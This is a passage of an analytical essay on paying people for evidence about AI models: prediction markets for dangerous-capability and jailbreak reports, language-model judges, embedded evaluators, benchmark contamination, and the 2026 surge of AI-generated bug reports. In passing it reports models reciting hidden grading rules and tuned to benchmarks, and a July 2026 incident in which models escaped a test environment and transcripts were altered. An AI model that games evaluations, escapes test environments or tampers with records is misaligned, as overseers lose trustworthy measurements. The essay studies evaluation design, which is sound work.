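A finder without money to trade can still lose most of the reward. Suppose the market opens at 10%, which makes the ceiling $23,026, and a finder who can't trade submits conclusive proof that lowers *b* to $8,000. The finder receives $4,605 once the sponsor confirms the capability. The next person reads the proof, moves the price to nearly 100% and makes $18,421.

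A finder who can also afford to trade collects the whole $23,026, but would earn the same by trading and keeping the proof private. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that someone who is completely certain gains nothing by submitting evidence, but reply that nobody can express complete certainty in practice, because moving the price to 100% would take unlimited money. Near certainty has almost the same effect, however. A participant whose belief goes from 50% to 99% can expect $6,371 for improving the probability and only $112 for the evidence. The incentive to share is therefore weakest for the most decisive evidence, unless the contract pays out only when someone demonstrates the capability.

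Hossain and colleagues note that in the version that sells shares, new evidence changes the price even when nobody trades, because the shares already issued have more effect when *b* is smaller. By their formula, a fall in *b* from $10,000 to $8,000 would lower a price of 10% to 6%, even if the new evidence showed that the capability was real. The submitter or someone else would then have to buy shares to correct the price.

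The model leaves out the cost of obtaining evidence, which Hossain and colleagues list as an open problem. For dangerous capabilities, this is often the main cost. Suppose a study costs $60,000 and its results would reduce *b* by a fifth. At a price of 50%, *b* would have to be about $433,000 for the evidence payment to cover the study. If the market had opened at that price, the sponsor's maximum loss would be $300,000. If traders had already moved the price from 50% to 95%, *b* would have to be about $1.5 million, and the maximum loss would be over $1 million.

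### Measuring the quality of evidence

If an outside test will eventually settle the market, Hossain and colleagues suggest using a language model to score the evidence. The judge model gives a probability based on everything submitted so far, and another after reading the new submission. The quality score rises by the relative entropy between the two. Irrelevant or repeated evidence should leave a competent judge's probability unchanged and earn nothing.

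Paying participants for how far their evidence moves the judge rewards persuasiveness, so a convincing forgery earns as much as a real log. Participants can also exploit the order of submission: someone with two results that cancel out could submit the alarming one first and the reassuring one later, and be paid for both shifts, even though submitting them together would earn almost nothing.

If the market has to settle itself, the suggested score for comparing models on a question is the number that fail it divided by the number that pass. With four models, a question that only one can answer scores 3, and a question that all four can answer scores zero. Gensyn argues that high-scoring questions are the most useful for choosing a model, which is reasonable. For dangerous capabilities, the score would be badly misleading, because evidence that all four models can help with a weapon would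 earn nothing.

### Settling the market from its own evidence

When no outside test is available, an evidence market closes after it has collected a set number of pieces of evidence, *K*. The operator calculates the share that supports each outcome, *θ*ᵢ, and then draws the winning outcome at random with these probabilities:

chance of outcome *i* = exp(*θ*ᵢ/*τ*) / Σ exp(*θ*ⱼ/*τ*)

The temperature, *τ*, determines how random the draw is. The outcome with the most support nearly always wins when *τ* is low, but all outcomes have nearly equal chances when it is high.

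The randomness is meant to discourage people from hiding evidence. Suppose a participant holds 10 of the 100 pieces of evidence that will settle a contract, and all 10 support the capability. If the outcome depended strictly on the majority, the participant could bet against the capability and withhold those 10 pieces. Hossain and colleagues prove a limit on how much withholding evidence can change the probability of each outcome, and the limit falls as the temperature rises.

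| Temperature | Most that withholding 10 of 100 pieces can change the probability | Chance of settling on "capable" if 80 of 100 pieces support it | Chance if all 100 do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 percentage points | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 | 5 percentage points | 65% | 73% |
| 10 | 0.5 percentage points | 51% | 52% |

The paper's truthfulness result is therefore approximate. Whatever others do, a participant who submits all their evidence and their honest probability earns at most a small amount, *ε*, less than they would by withholding evidence. The operator can make *ε* as small as it likes by raising the temperature, but this moves the market's outcome closer to a coin flip. Suppose *b* starts at $10,000, one participant holds a tenth of the evidence and the operator wants withholding to gain them no more than $100. The formula in the proof calls for a temperature of about 41.5.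 Even if every piece of evidence supported the capability, the market would then settle on "capable" only 50.6% of the time. The formula may be stricter than necessary, but the operator would still have to give up some clarity in the result to encourage honesty.

Hossain and colleagues reply that the sponsor can ignore the draw and read the answer from the evidence. Gensyn describes the draw as only the payout engine, which can be noisy without affecting the answer. That is a good defence if the sponsor mainly wants the evidence. But at such a high temperature, the price stays close to 50% and forecasting earns practically nothing. The scheme is then a fixed budget that pays for evidence according to a quality score, which a sponsor could set up without a market.

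Counting the share of evidence on each side also works better for comparing models than for determining what one model can do. If a model fails at 99 break-in attempts and succeeds at one under proper controls, it is capable of the break-in, but the market would count 99 pieces of evidence against the capability and one for it. A sponsor could instead ask how often the model succeeds under fixed conditions, although people might then submit large numbers of easy failures.

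### Language-model judges and stakes

The truthfulness result covers people who withhold evidence, not people who invent it. To keep out false, irrelevant and duplicate submissions, Hossain and colleagues propose the following procedure:

1. A language model accepts or rejects each submission and gives its reasons.
2. For a limited time, anyone can bid for the right to challenge the decision by offering to stake money on it.
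3. The winning challenger submits a written argument.
4. The model reconsiders with the whole history in front of it.
5. If it reverses its decision, the challenger gets the stake back and a small reward from the market's transaction fees. Otherwise, the challenger loses the stake.

The stake discourages frivolous challenges. With a $1,000 stake and a $200 reward, a challenge is worthwhile only for someone who thinks it has at least an 83% chance of success. If a reversal would also increase the value of the challenger's shares by $5,000, a 16% chance is enough. The people with the most reason to challenge may therefore be those with the largest bets, not necessarily those who know the most. Hossain and colleagues would cap the stakes so that rich traders can't dominate the disputes, and they acknowledge that the judge remains a single point of failure.

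Prediction markets already have trouble with disputes of this kind. Gensyn describes a Polymarket contract from mid-2025 on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had worn a suit, with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake. The result flipped from "yes" to "no" over nine days of disputes before a vote, weighted by how much of a digital token each voter held, settled it. A question about whether a model gave "meaningful" help with a weapon would be even easier to dispute, and far fewer voters would understand it.

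A language model can check whether a log is consistent, but it can't verify from the text alone that the attack happened, so someone has to rerun it. Trading can continue during the check because the paper's method charges each trader the highest price that could turn out to be correct, then refunds any difference. Suppose a trader buys 10,000 shares at a price of 50% while unverified evidence might lower *b* from $10,000 to $8,000. The trader pays $6,470 immediately and, if the evidence proves worthless, gets $269 back when the check is finished, even if that takes two months.

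The market model makes all evidence public so that later traders can learn from it. Gensyn considers this a major benefit because the market produces a test that anyone can reuse. For a biological capability, the evidence could also include instructions that anyone could follow, so the sponsor would have to restrict both the evidence and the trading to vetted people.

### Can forecasters' reports replace the truth?

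Peer prediction pays people according to how their reports relate to other people's, without anyone establishing the truth. In the simplest version, two reviewers read the same transcript and each earn $100 if they agree on whether the model gave dangerous help. This discourages an expert from reporting a danger that others miss. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that the other reviewer will call the transcript safe, she can expect $80 for saying "safe" and only $20 for truthfully saying "dangerous". The reviewers could also call everything safe and each collect $100 per transcript without reading anything.

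More sophisticated versions compare answers over many similar tasks. For example, a sponsor could pay two reviewers based on how much more often they agree about the same transcript than about different ones. Reviewers who always answered "safe" would earn nothing. This might work for a developer with 10,000 transcripts to label, but a claim that a model can break into a network is a single case with no similar tasks for comparison.

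Hossain and colleagues reject peer prediction as a way to verify evidence, because the reviewers may also be traders. A reviewer who already holds shares wants to approve only evidence that supports that position. A reviewer who plans to trade later wants to reject everything, since good evidence lowers *b* and leaves less money to earn.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use a later forecaster instead of a peer. People forecast in turn, and each can see all the earlier forecasts. After each one, the market closes with a small fixed probability, and the last forecast stands in for the truth. If the last forecaster gives outcome *i* a probability of *r*ᵢ, someone who moved the probabilities from *p*ᵢ to *p*ᵢ′ receives

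payment = *b* Σ *r*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ′/*p*ᵢ)

Suppose *b* is $10,000 and a finder raises the probability of a capability from 10% to 60%. If the last forecaster puts it at 80%, the finder earns $12,712. If the last forecaster doesn't believe the finding and says 10%, the finder loses $5,507, even if the capability is real.

The final few forecasters receive a flat fee because too few people follow them to outweigh a misleading report. Everyone else does best by reporting honestly if they expect others to do the same and enough well-informed forecasters come after them. Forecasters who all repeat the current forecast earn nothing, which removes the main incentive to agree without adding information. The sponsor's loss is bounded if one final forecast determines all the payments, but has no limit if the reference forecast keeps changing.

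The design works only if other people know enough to recognise a correct forecast. Srinivasan and colleagues assume that everyone starts from the same beliefs, that each person's information is independent of the others', given the true answer, and that nobody's information is too weak or too strong. If everyone has run a test that is right 80% of the time, their formula requires six later forecasters to guarantee that the finder will be honest. If the finder's test is right 99% of the time and some of the others' tests are right only 55% of the time, it requires about 1,760. The formula excludes conclusive proof because it assumes that any piece of evidence could also have turned up if the opposite answer were true.

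The guarantee also leaves out the cost of effort. Srinivasan and colleagues describe the experimental results for peer prediction so far as limited and mixed. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is more sceptical. It compares a self-resolving market to a bubble with no fundamental value. It discusses a replication market that the organisers settled on the final prices because the replications were taking too long. The market predicted 75% of the replication outcomes correctly, but this isn't evidence for self-resolution, because the traders thought they were in an ordinary market.

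Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that a sponsor with access to enough trusted people could make them the final forecasters. This would make much more sense for a dangerous capability if they were experts who could examine the evidence. But a sponsor that has already hired such experts could also just ask them to investigate the model.

### Paying evaluators for their time

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that outside evaluators would work inside their companies. These evaluators can study models during training, talk to staff, and test finished products. Anthropic gave the first such access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish all its safety information because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Anthropic therefore wants evaluators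 to examine the information privately and publish their conclusions.

A Ukrainian news report (Sizov, 2026) describes the terms of the arrangement. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require them to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of its models' architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

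OpenAI chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for its first pilots, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their initial work focuses on alignment and safeguards rather than dangerous capabilities, but the method of payment would suit both. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. If each cost an illustrative $20,000 a month, the total would be $480,000, whatever they found.

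A fixed contract like this also has bounded cost, and it pays for the search directly. In the earlier LMSR example, a $2,000 search for a failure with a 10% chance of existing required a ceiling of $35,644. With the same odds, an LMSR would need a ceiling of about $8.6 million to motivate a $480,000 search. The sponsor would pay only $480,000 on average but would need to have the full $8.6 million available, and evaluators who found nothing and bet accordingly would have to risk losing millions.

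Evaluators on a fixed fee have no financial reason to exaggerate what they find, and when they find nothing, they can describe how hard they tested the model. But the fee doesn't reward them for working harder or finding something surprising. They may also be reluctant to upset a client who decides whether to hire them again.

Evaluators' independence is a particular concern when the developer pays them. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. It also has a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic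 will pay Accenture but thinks pooled or government funding would be better. A firm of Accenture's size could probably survive losing Anthropic as a client, but its evaluation team might not.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has avoided this problem by taking no payment from OpenAI except for computing costs. However, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes other limits. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. It can ask Transluce to remove non-public information from the report, and Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI. The last restriction matters because, as Apollo Research argues, some of the most serious risks may arise before release. Transluce will publish a list of the access it requested and OpenAI's decisions, and an OpenAI Foundation board committee will receive the full report.

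Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Vetted evaluators could also make it easier to reward outsiders. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. Suppose a developer claims that its model can't complete a particular network attack with 100 hours of expert help. A finder who disagrees could give their method in confidence to the evaluators, who could test it on a frozen copy of the model for a flat fee. The 100-hour limit would set in advance how much effort to put into getting the model to complete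 the attack, and the finder could earn a fixed bounty without staking money or showing the method to other traders.

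## Can reports of benchmark contamination be priced?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing models. Its scores can mislead because of contamination or errors in the test, such as a wrong answer in the key. An error affects every model tested, and an expert can prove it from the question alone. Contamination depends on a model's training history, so a benchmark can be sound for one model and useless for another.

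An error in a benchmark's answer key sometimes helps prove contamination. If the key gives an odd wrong answer and a model gives the same one, the model was probably trained on the key.

### What a reporter can show

The simplest evidence a reporter can offer is a copy of the test questions and answers found on a public website or in a published training dataset. This shows only that a developer could have trained on them. Searching for leaked text also misses reworded copies. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites an experiment in which rephrased test questions got past the usual overlap filters, and training on them raised a fairly small model to GPT-4's level.

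A statistical test looks for signs that a model has seen the questions before, such as predicting their wording unusually well or filling in an answer option that the tester has hidden. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites an audit in which GPT-4 filled in the hidden option in 57% of cases on MMLU, a popular test of academic knowledge. That is well above chance, but a model can sometimes work out a missing option from the rest of the question.

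A model that recites benchmark questions that were not in its prompt is much harder to explain away. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) looked for this in 20 benchmarks and four base models, which developers have not yet trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it answered. Any base model will continue with more questions in the same format, but some of these models wrote out other questions from the same benchmark. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including any answer options and the reference answer.

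Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base solved one programming problem from the HumanEval benchmark and then wrote out the next four in order, including their reference solutions and the typo "examble".

| Base model | HumanEval recited | GSM8K (school maths) recited | OpenBookQA (science) recited | Average score on 20 benchmarks | Average with recited questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 0% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
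| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7% | 5.1% | 0% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 4.4% | 0% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.4% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

The last column shows the study's Anti-Hack score, which gives no credit for recited questions but still counts them in the total. ERNIE drops from first place to last on this score.

The Anti-Hack score underestimates what a model can do, because it counts every leaked question as a failure. It lowers ERNIE's GSM8K score from 91.2 to 17.2. But ERNIE correctly answered about 86% of the questions it did not recite, compared with 92% of those it did. The leak may therefore have added only a few points, although ERNIE could also have memorised questions that it never recited.

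A model that recites nothing may still be contaminated, according to the study. HumanEval+ reuses HumanEval's problems with more tests and different reference solutions, and the strict matching rule found only 6.1% of it in ERNIE's output. The rule can also suggest contamination where there is none. All four models appeared to recite 13–14% of WinoGrande, but its sentences come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model that has just read one can easily write the other.

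Agents can recite hidden grading rules too. One task in the Terminal-Bench benchmark asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach without specifying vocal ranges. When the researchers asked Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden tests check. This is weak evidence, since any harmony textbook gives typical ranges. Schaeffer and Räuker, whose earlier report the study replicates, found more convincing evidence when they edited a task to contradict a hidden rule and the model kept following the old rule.

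The remaining kind of evidence is a drop in score on fresh or altered questions. The study reran MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar programming tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. These drops suggest that the developers tuned their models to the original benchmark, though not necessarily by training them on its questions.

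### What only the developer can confirm

In August 2026, Angulo and colleagues proposed a taxonomy that sorts contamination by which precautions fail to prevent it.

| Type | What gives the model its advantage | What can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test question was in its training data | Keeping the test private |
| Derivative | The document behind the question was in its training data | Questions that need several sources |
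| Temporal | It trained on data from after the answer became known | Questions about matters still unresolved when training ended |
| Distributional | It trained on many questions with the same pattern | Altered or newly generated questions |
| Acquired | It found the answer during the test | Isolating the model and reviewing transcripts |

Keeping a test private prevents only direct contamination. For example, a model may still score higher on a private medical exam based on published case reports if those reports were in its training data.

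Outsiders can check for distributional contamination by altering the questions and testing the model again. Confirming the direct, derivative or temporal kinds often requires the training data or a verified cutoff date, which only the developer has. Evidence of acquired contamination is usually in the transcripts, which belong to whoever ran the test and can be unreliable. Angulo and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which models escaped from a test environment and investigators found that the transcripts had been altered.

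The categories are also hard to apply. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders read 41 system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports and record what each disclosed about one test. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 if people agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. Across the eight items they coded, kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, with a median of 0.21. When one coder repeated part of the work, kappa was 0.84.

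Some of these values are low only because almost none of the documents contained anything on the subject. For example, the coders agreed 79% of the time about derivative contamination and still scored 0.00. But they agreed only 55% of the time about acquired contamination, and many of their disagreements were about whether the category applied. Judging whether a model was actually contaminated would be harder than the coders' task, which was only to judge what had been disclosed in the documents.

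A contract on whether a model "is contaminated" would be badly designed, because traders would be betting on how a judge interprets the word and on whether the developer tells the truth about its training data. An evaluator inside the company could search the data for exact copies of benchmark questions, but might miss rewritten ones.

### How much is a statistical test worth?

Suppose a reporter runs a statistical test on 80 combinations of model and benchmark, the same number as in the November study. Eight of them, or 10%, are contaminated. The test detects 80% of the contaminated ones (its power) and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. On average, it flags 6.4 contaminated combinations and 3.6 clean ones, so a positive result raises the probability of contamination from 0.10 to only 0.64:

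(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.64

A fixed bounty for every positive result would pay for a false alarm more than a third of the time. Reporters could also make false alarms more common by running many tests and reporting only the positive results. Someone who ran ten unrelated tests on a clean benchmark would have a 40% chance of at least one positive result.

An LMSR pays less for weak evidence. Suppose a yes-or-no contract with *b* at $5,000 opens at 10%, and a reporter's contamination test comes back positive, which should lead them to move the price to 64%. They would earn $9,281 if the model is contaminated and lose $4,581 if it isn't. Before running the test, they could expect to earn about $740 by trading on its result, whether positive or negative. But somebody has to settle the contract, and often only the developer has proof.

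Recital of test questions is a better basis for a fixed bounty. Suppose that, under the study's method, half of contaminated models recite test questions and one in a thousand clean models appears to. A recital then raises the probability of contamination from 10% to 98%, and the sponsor can check it by rerunning the prompt. The sponsor should pay per leaked benchmark rather than per question. ERNIE recited 158 of HumanEval's 164 problems, so at $250 a problem, one script could earn $39,500. The sponsor would also need to exclude benchmarks like WinoGrande, where a model can produce a match without having seen the question.

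The method works best on models with published weights, because the reporter has to make the model continue past its answer. Developers of closed models rarely give the public access to a base model.

### The Humanity's Last Exam bounty

The closest precedent is a bounty for reporting errors rather than contamination. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. The organisers offered question writers $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

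According to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a question reached human reviewers only if it stumped leading models. Writers made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions reached review. Reviewers did not have to verify an answer in full if that would take more than five minutes.

This process tends to let through questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and all of those got past the models, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers, or 27%.

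The organisers launched the bounty because of this gap in the review, according to their Nature article, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). They asked for reports of wrong answers and serious mistakes in the wording of questions, and checked each report by hand, consulting the question's author where appropriate.

Scale AI published the terms of the bounty, which closed on March 21, 2025:

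- **Duplicates:** the first person to report an error had priority.
- **Rewards:** the terms named no amounts and guaranteed no payment, however serious the error.
- **Judging:** the organisers had sole discretion over which reports were valid and what they were worth. They could reduce, deny or revoke a reward at any time, for any reason.
- **Secrecy:** participants had to report errors through a private form. Anyone who posted a question or error publicly was disqualified.
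- **Eligibility:** employees, contractors and affiliates of the two organisations could not take part.
- **Payment and publicity:** the organisers promised to pay within 30 days of validating a report, and to publish a list of reported errors. They could also publish the reporter's name.

The secrecy made sense, since public corrections could put the right answers into future models' training data. The lack of a stated price is harder to justify. Suppose an expert values their time at $100 an hour, needs an hour to check a question and has an 18% chance of finding an error. They would need about $556 per error to break even, and more if somebody else might report it first. They couldn't tell from the terms whether they would be paid that much.

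Within six months of the deadline, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, had used human experts and AI to examine the text-only chemistry and biology questions. It concluded that about 29% had answers that were wrong or misleading according to published research, as The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

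The organisers responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, and found that experts disputed about 18% of the answers. If one dissenting expert was enough to count a question as disputed, the figure rose to 25%. They estimate the rate for the whole public set at 15.4%, or about 385 questions. A disputed answer is not always wrong. In several cases, confirming the answer required something only one reviewer knew of, such as a decades-old paper.

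These estimates suggest that the bounty left many doubtful answers in at least some subjects. They don't show how many errors the bounty removed, because nobody counted the errors beforehand. A bounty with an unknown reward will mainly attract people who have already noticed a mistake, since it gives others little reason to work through hundreds of questions, most of which are fine. Paying experts $100 per question to check them all would have cost $250,000, half of what the organisers offered the question writers.

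### A contract on the score gap

A sponsor can ask how far a model's score falls on new questions, which avoids having to decide whether the model is contaminated. The score gap is the model's score on the public test minus its score on a fresh set of questions matched for subject, format and difficulty. Anyone with both sets of questions and access to the model can measure the gap without seeing the training data.

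Suppose the sponsor opens an LMSR market on four possible ranges for the gap. It sets *b* at $5,000 and gives each range an opening probability of 0.25, so it can lose at most $5,000 × ln 4, or $6,931. A reporter who has seen the model recite many of the public questions raises the probability of the top range to 0.80.

| Score gap | Opening probability | After the reporter's trade | Reporter's profit or loss if this range is correct |
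|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 points, or higher on the fresh set | 0.25 | 0.067 | −$6,609 |
| 2 to under 5 points | 0.25 | 0.067 | −$6,609 |
| 5 to under 10 points | 0.25 | 0.067 | −$6,609 |
| 10 points or more | 0.25 | 0.80 | +$5,816 |

If the gap is at least 10 points, the reporter earns $5,000 × ln(0.80/0.25), or $5,816. Later traders can earn up to $1,116 by moving the probability from 0.80 toward 1. A reporter who believes the probability is 0.80 expects to make $3,331 but has to deposit $6,609 first.

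Someone with equally good evidence that the benchmark is still sound can earn the same $5,816 by raising the probability of the lowest range to 0.80. A contamination bounty would pay them nothing, even though evaluators need to know which benchmarks they can still trust.

A reporter shouldn't be too confident about the size of the gap just because a model recites a benchmark. ERNIE recited most of GSM8K but did nearly as well on the questions it didn't recite. A reporter who wrongly infers a large gap from a large leak loses money in this market.

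The sponsor should take the same precautions here as with the held-out prompts discussed earlier. It should commit to the fresh questions before trading opens, ban their writers from trading, and freeze the model and the test settings. It should also use the questions only once, because they may enter training data after a developer's servers have processed them.

The fresh set has to be large. Suppose a model would get 60% of both public and fresh questions right in the long run. If the public test has 2,500 questions and the fresh set has 300, luck alone will produce a gap of two points or more about 25% of the time. With 3,000 fresh questions, the probability falls to about 7%. Writing that many makes sense only for a sponsor that needs new questions anyway.

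The sponsor would do better to plan for this when creating the benchmark. It could write one large pool of questions, publish a random half and keep the rest private, so that the two halves match on average. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam have a private set, and they collected a second one from late contributors whose questions they consider similar in difficulty and quality. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* also announces HLE-Rolling, a version that the organisers plan to update regularly.

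### What else could cause a gap?

A model may score lower on the fresh questions because they are harder or because their answer key has more errors. Suppose a clean model answers 70% of questions correctly but gets no credit when the key is wrong. If the public test has been thoroughly checked and only 5% of its keys are wrong, the model scores 66.5%. If the fresh set was written in a hurry and 18% of its keys are wrong, the model scores 57.4% there. Key errors alone would produce this nine-point gap, without any contamination. If the error rates were reversed, they could hide the gap that a contaminated model would otherwise show.

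The way the organisers select questions can also create a gap. Wohnig and colleagues describe two models that each solve half of all possible questions. If the test contains only questions that the first model solved and the second failed, the first will look far better. Humanity's Last Exam favours newer models in this way, because its questions had to stump a particular group of older ones. If the sponsor doesn't filter the fresh questions using the same older models, those models will score higher on the fresh set than on the original. Other models may score higher or lower, depending on how difficult the fresh set is.

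A model can also do well on the public test because its developer trained it on thousands of similar questions, but not on the test itself. Angulo and colleagues would call this distributional contamination, while *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls it "benchmaxxing" and treats it separately from leakage. A model with web access might also look up the public answers during the test. Angulo and colleagues describe a gap too large to be chance as "evidence, not proof" of distributional contamination, and the same caution applies to the other types.

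The sponsor could correct for some of these problems by testing a few older models that finished training before the benchmark came out. If their scores drop by 6 points on the fresh set and the new model's score drops by 14, the contract could settle on the difference of 8. The sponsor shouldn't use models that were used to filter the public questions, because their public scores are artificially low. A correction based on much weaker models may also be misleading, since a question too hard for them may be easy for the new model.

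Even with these corrections, the contract prices only how much a score falls on new questions. That is enough for someone deciding how far to trust a benchmark, but it doesn't show that the developer cheated.

### Unpaid registers and staked tests

An unpaid register costs much less than a market. In 2024, for example, the organisers of CONDA, a workshop on data contamination, opened a public database where anyone could submit evidence that a dataset or model contained test material. Such a register can collect leaked text, recitations and statistical results without reducing them to a single yes-or-no verdict, and contributors can correct each other's entries.

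But volunteers will mostly report what is easy to find, such as copies of questions in public datasets. They have little reason to spend a week on a closed model or to record that a benchmark appears clean, so a missing entry may mean only that nobody has looked. A sponsor could pay a flat fee for checks of important benchmarks, whatever the results. It could also use the register to set a market's opening probabilities, so that the subsidy doesn't go to the first person who reads the register.

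Angulo and colleagues propose a disclosure form on which whoever publishes a score would state whether they controlled each of the five types of contamination. They could answer "unknown" and explain that nobody outside the developer could check, that they didn't check, or that the information is confidential. Such forms would show outsiders which gaps are worth investigating, but the answers are self-reported, and a false one carries no penalty unless somebody exposes it. Of the documents the coders examined, only 5% fully described their controls on direct contamination, and none addressed all five types.

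Other researchers want to put money behind the tests themselves. Wohnig and colleagues propose PeerBench, a platform for secret tests, and have built a prototype. In the ideal version, test writers and reviewers deposit collateral, which the platform can take if they misbehave and use to reward honest participants. It works as follows:

1. A writer submits a test and publishes a cryptographic commitment to it.
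2. The platform runs the test once on every registered model.
3. At least three reviewers look at a small random part of the test and rate it from −1 to 2.
4. The average rating and the writer's reputation determine how much the test counts towards models' scores.
5. The platform eventually retires the test and publishes everything, so anyone can check it.

Test writers therefore stake money on the quality of their own tests, while a score-gap trader bets on how a model will do on tests someone else wrote. PeerBench could also supply the questions for a score-gap contract, with retired tests as the public set and live ones as the fresh set.

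Its formula sets a test's weight at 0.7 times the test's rating plus up to 0.6 for the writer's reputation, with a minimum of zero. Oddly, a test that reviewers rate at −0.5 still gets a weight of 0.25 if its writer has the best reputation.

A more serious problem is that the reviewers have the same incentive to agree as in simple peer prediction. PeerBench scores them on how closely their ratings follow the consensus and lets them see the other ratings of the same test, so their safest strategy is to copy those ratings.

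The commitment stops a writer from changing a test but not from showing it to a developer. Wohnig and colleagues expect to catch this by comparing a model's scores across different writers' tests, which again requires interpreting a score gap. A writer who has staked $1,000 and has a 20% chance of getting caught has an expected loss of $200. A developer that wanted a better score could easily pay the writer more than that.

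## Which costs does the loss bound leave out?

The ceiling on an LMSR limits what the sponsor owes to traders. It doesn't limit what the sponsor spends on checking whether reported failures are real, and somebody has to do that before the contract can settle. If each check costs *c* and the sponsor makes *N* of them, its total exposure is

*b* ln(1/*p*₀) + *cN*

The sponsor chooses *b* and the opening probability *p*₀, but the people who send reports largely determine *N*.

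Suppose it costs $500 to have an expert rerun a reported biology jailbreak and read the answers. On the earlier jailbreak contract, with *b* at $10,000 and an opening probability of 10%, the exposure grows like this:

| Reports | Most the sponsor can pay traders | Cost of checking | Total exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $23,026 | $5,000 | $28,026 |
| 46 | $23,026 | $23,000 | $46,026 |
| 200 | $23,026 | $100,000 | $123,026 |
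| 1,000 | $23,026 | $500,000 | $523,026 |

Checking costs more than the rewards once about 46 reports come in. If 200 people send reports and all of them are wrong, the sponsor owes traders at most $1,054 but has still spent $100,000 on checking them. For a dangerous capability, checking a single report can cost more than the whole reward, as in the earlier network break-in example, where the 59 test runs cost $29,500.

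### The flood of reports in 2026

AI tools have made reports very easy to write, and several bounty programs for ordinary software closed or changed their terms in 2026 as a result. One of the first was the program for curl, a free data-transfer tool that runs on phones, cars and televisions. According to LWN, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, tried several ways to keep out worthless AI-generated reports. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. At the end of January, curl stopped paying for reports.

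The worthless reports mostly stopped, but curl's workload grew. In April, Stenberg (2026, *High-Quality Chaos*) wrote that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that 15–16% described real vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as before the flood. By late May, curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate (Stenberg, 2026, *The pressure*). It's unclear how much ending payouts improved the quality of reports, because AI tools were improving at the same time. Although curl's maximum payout is now zero, its maintainers still have to check six or seven reports for each real vulnerability, which would cost over $3,000 per vulnerability at $500 a check.

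In March, Bugcrowd, whose clients include OpenAI, reported that its queues had grown by more than 334% in three weeks, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Bugcrowd blamed novices who didn't check what their AI agents had produced, automated systems that sent reports in bulk, and security firms that were training AI on its verdicts. These firms sent vague reports from several accounts to learn which ones Bugcrowd would accept. Lower rewards might not deter these firms, because they value the verdict even when the report earns nothing.

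HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for flaws in open-source software, stopped taking submissions at the end of March, and the software company Nextcloud suspended its rewards in April. TYPO3, which makes software for managing websites, ended its public bounty because it had spent its whole bounty budget for 2026 and because reviewing the reports was taking too much of its security team's time, which the budget did not limit.

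GitHub, the code-hosting site, kept its public program but cut the reward for a critical flaw to $10,000, from between $20,000 and more than $30,000, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). A new invitation-only program pays at least $30,000 for a critical flaw. GitHub (2026) will invite anyone who has reported one critical flaw, two high-severity ones, four medium ones or seven low ones. The terms took effect on July 27.

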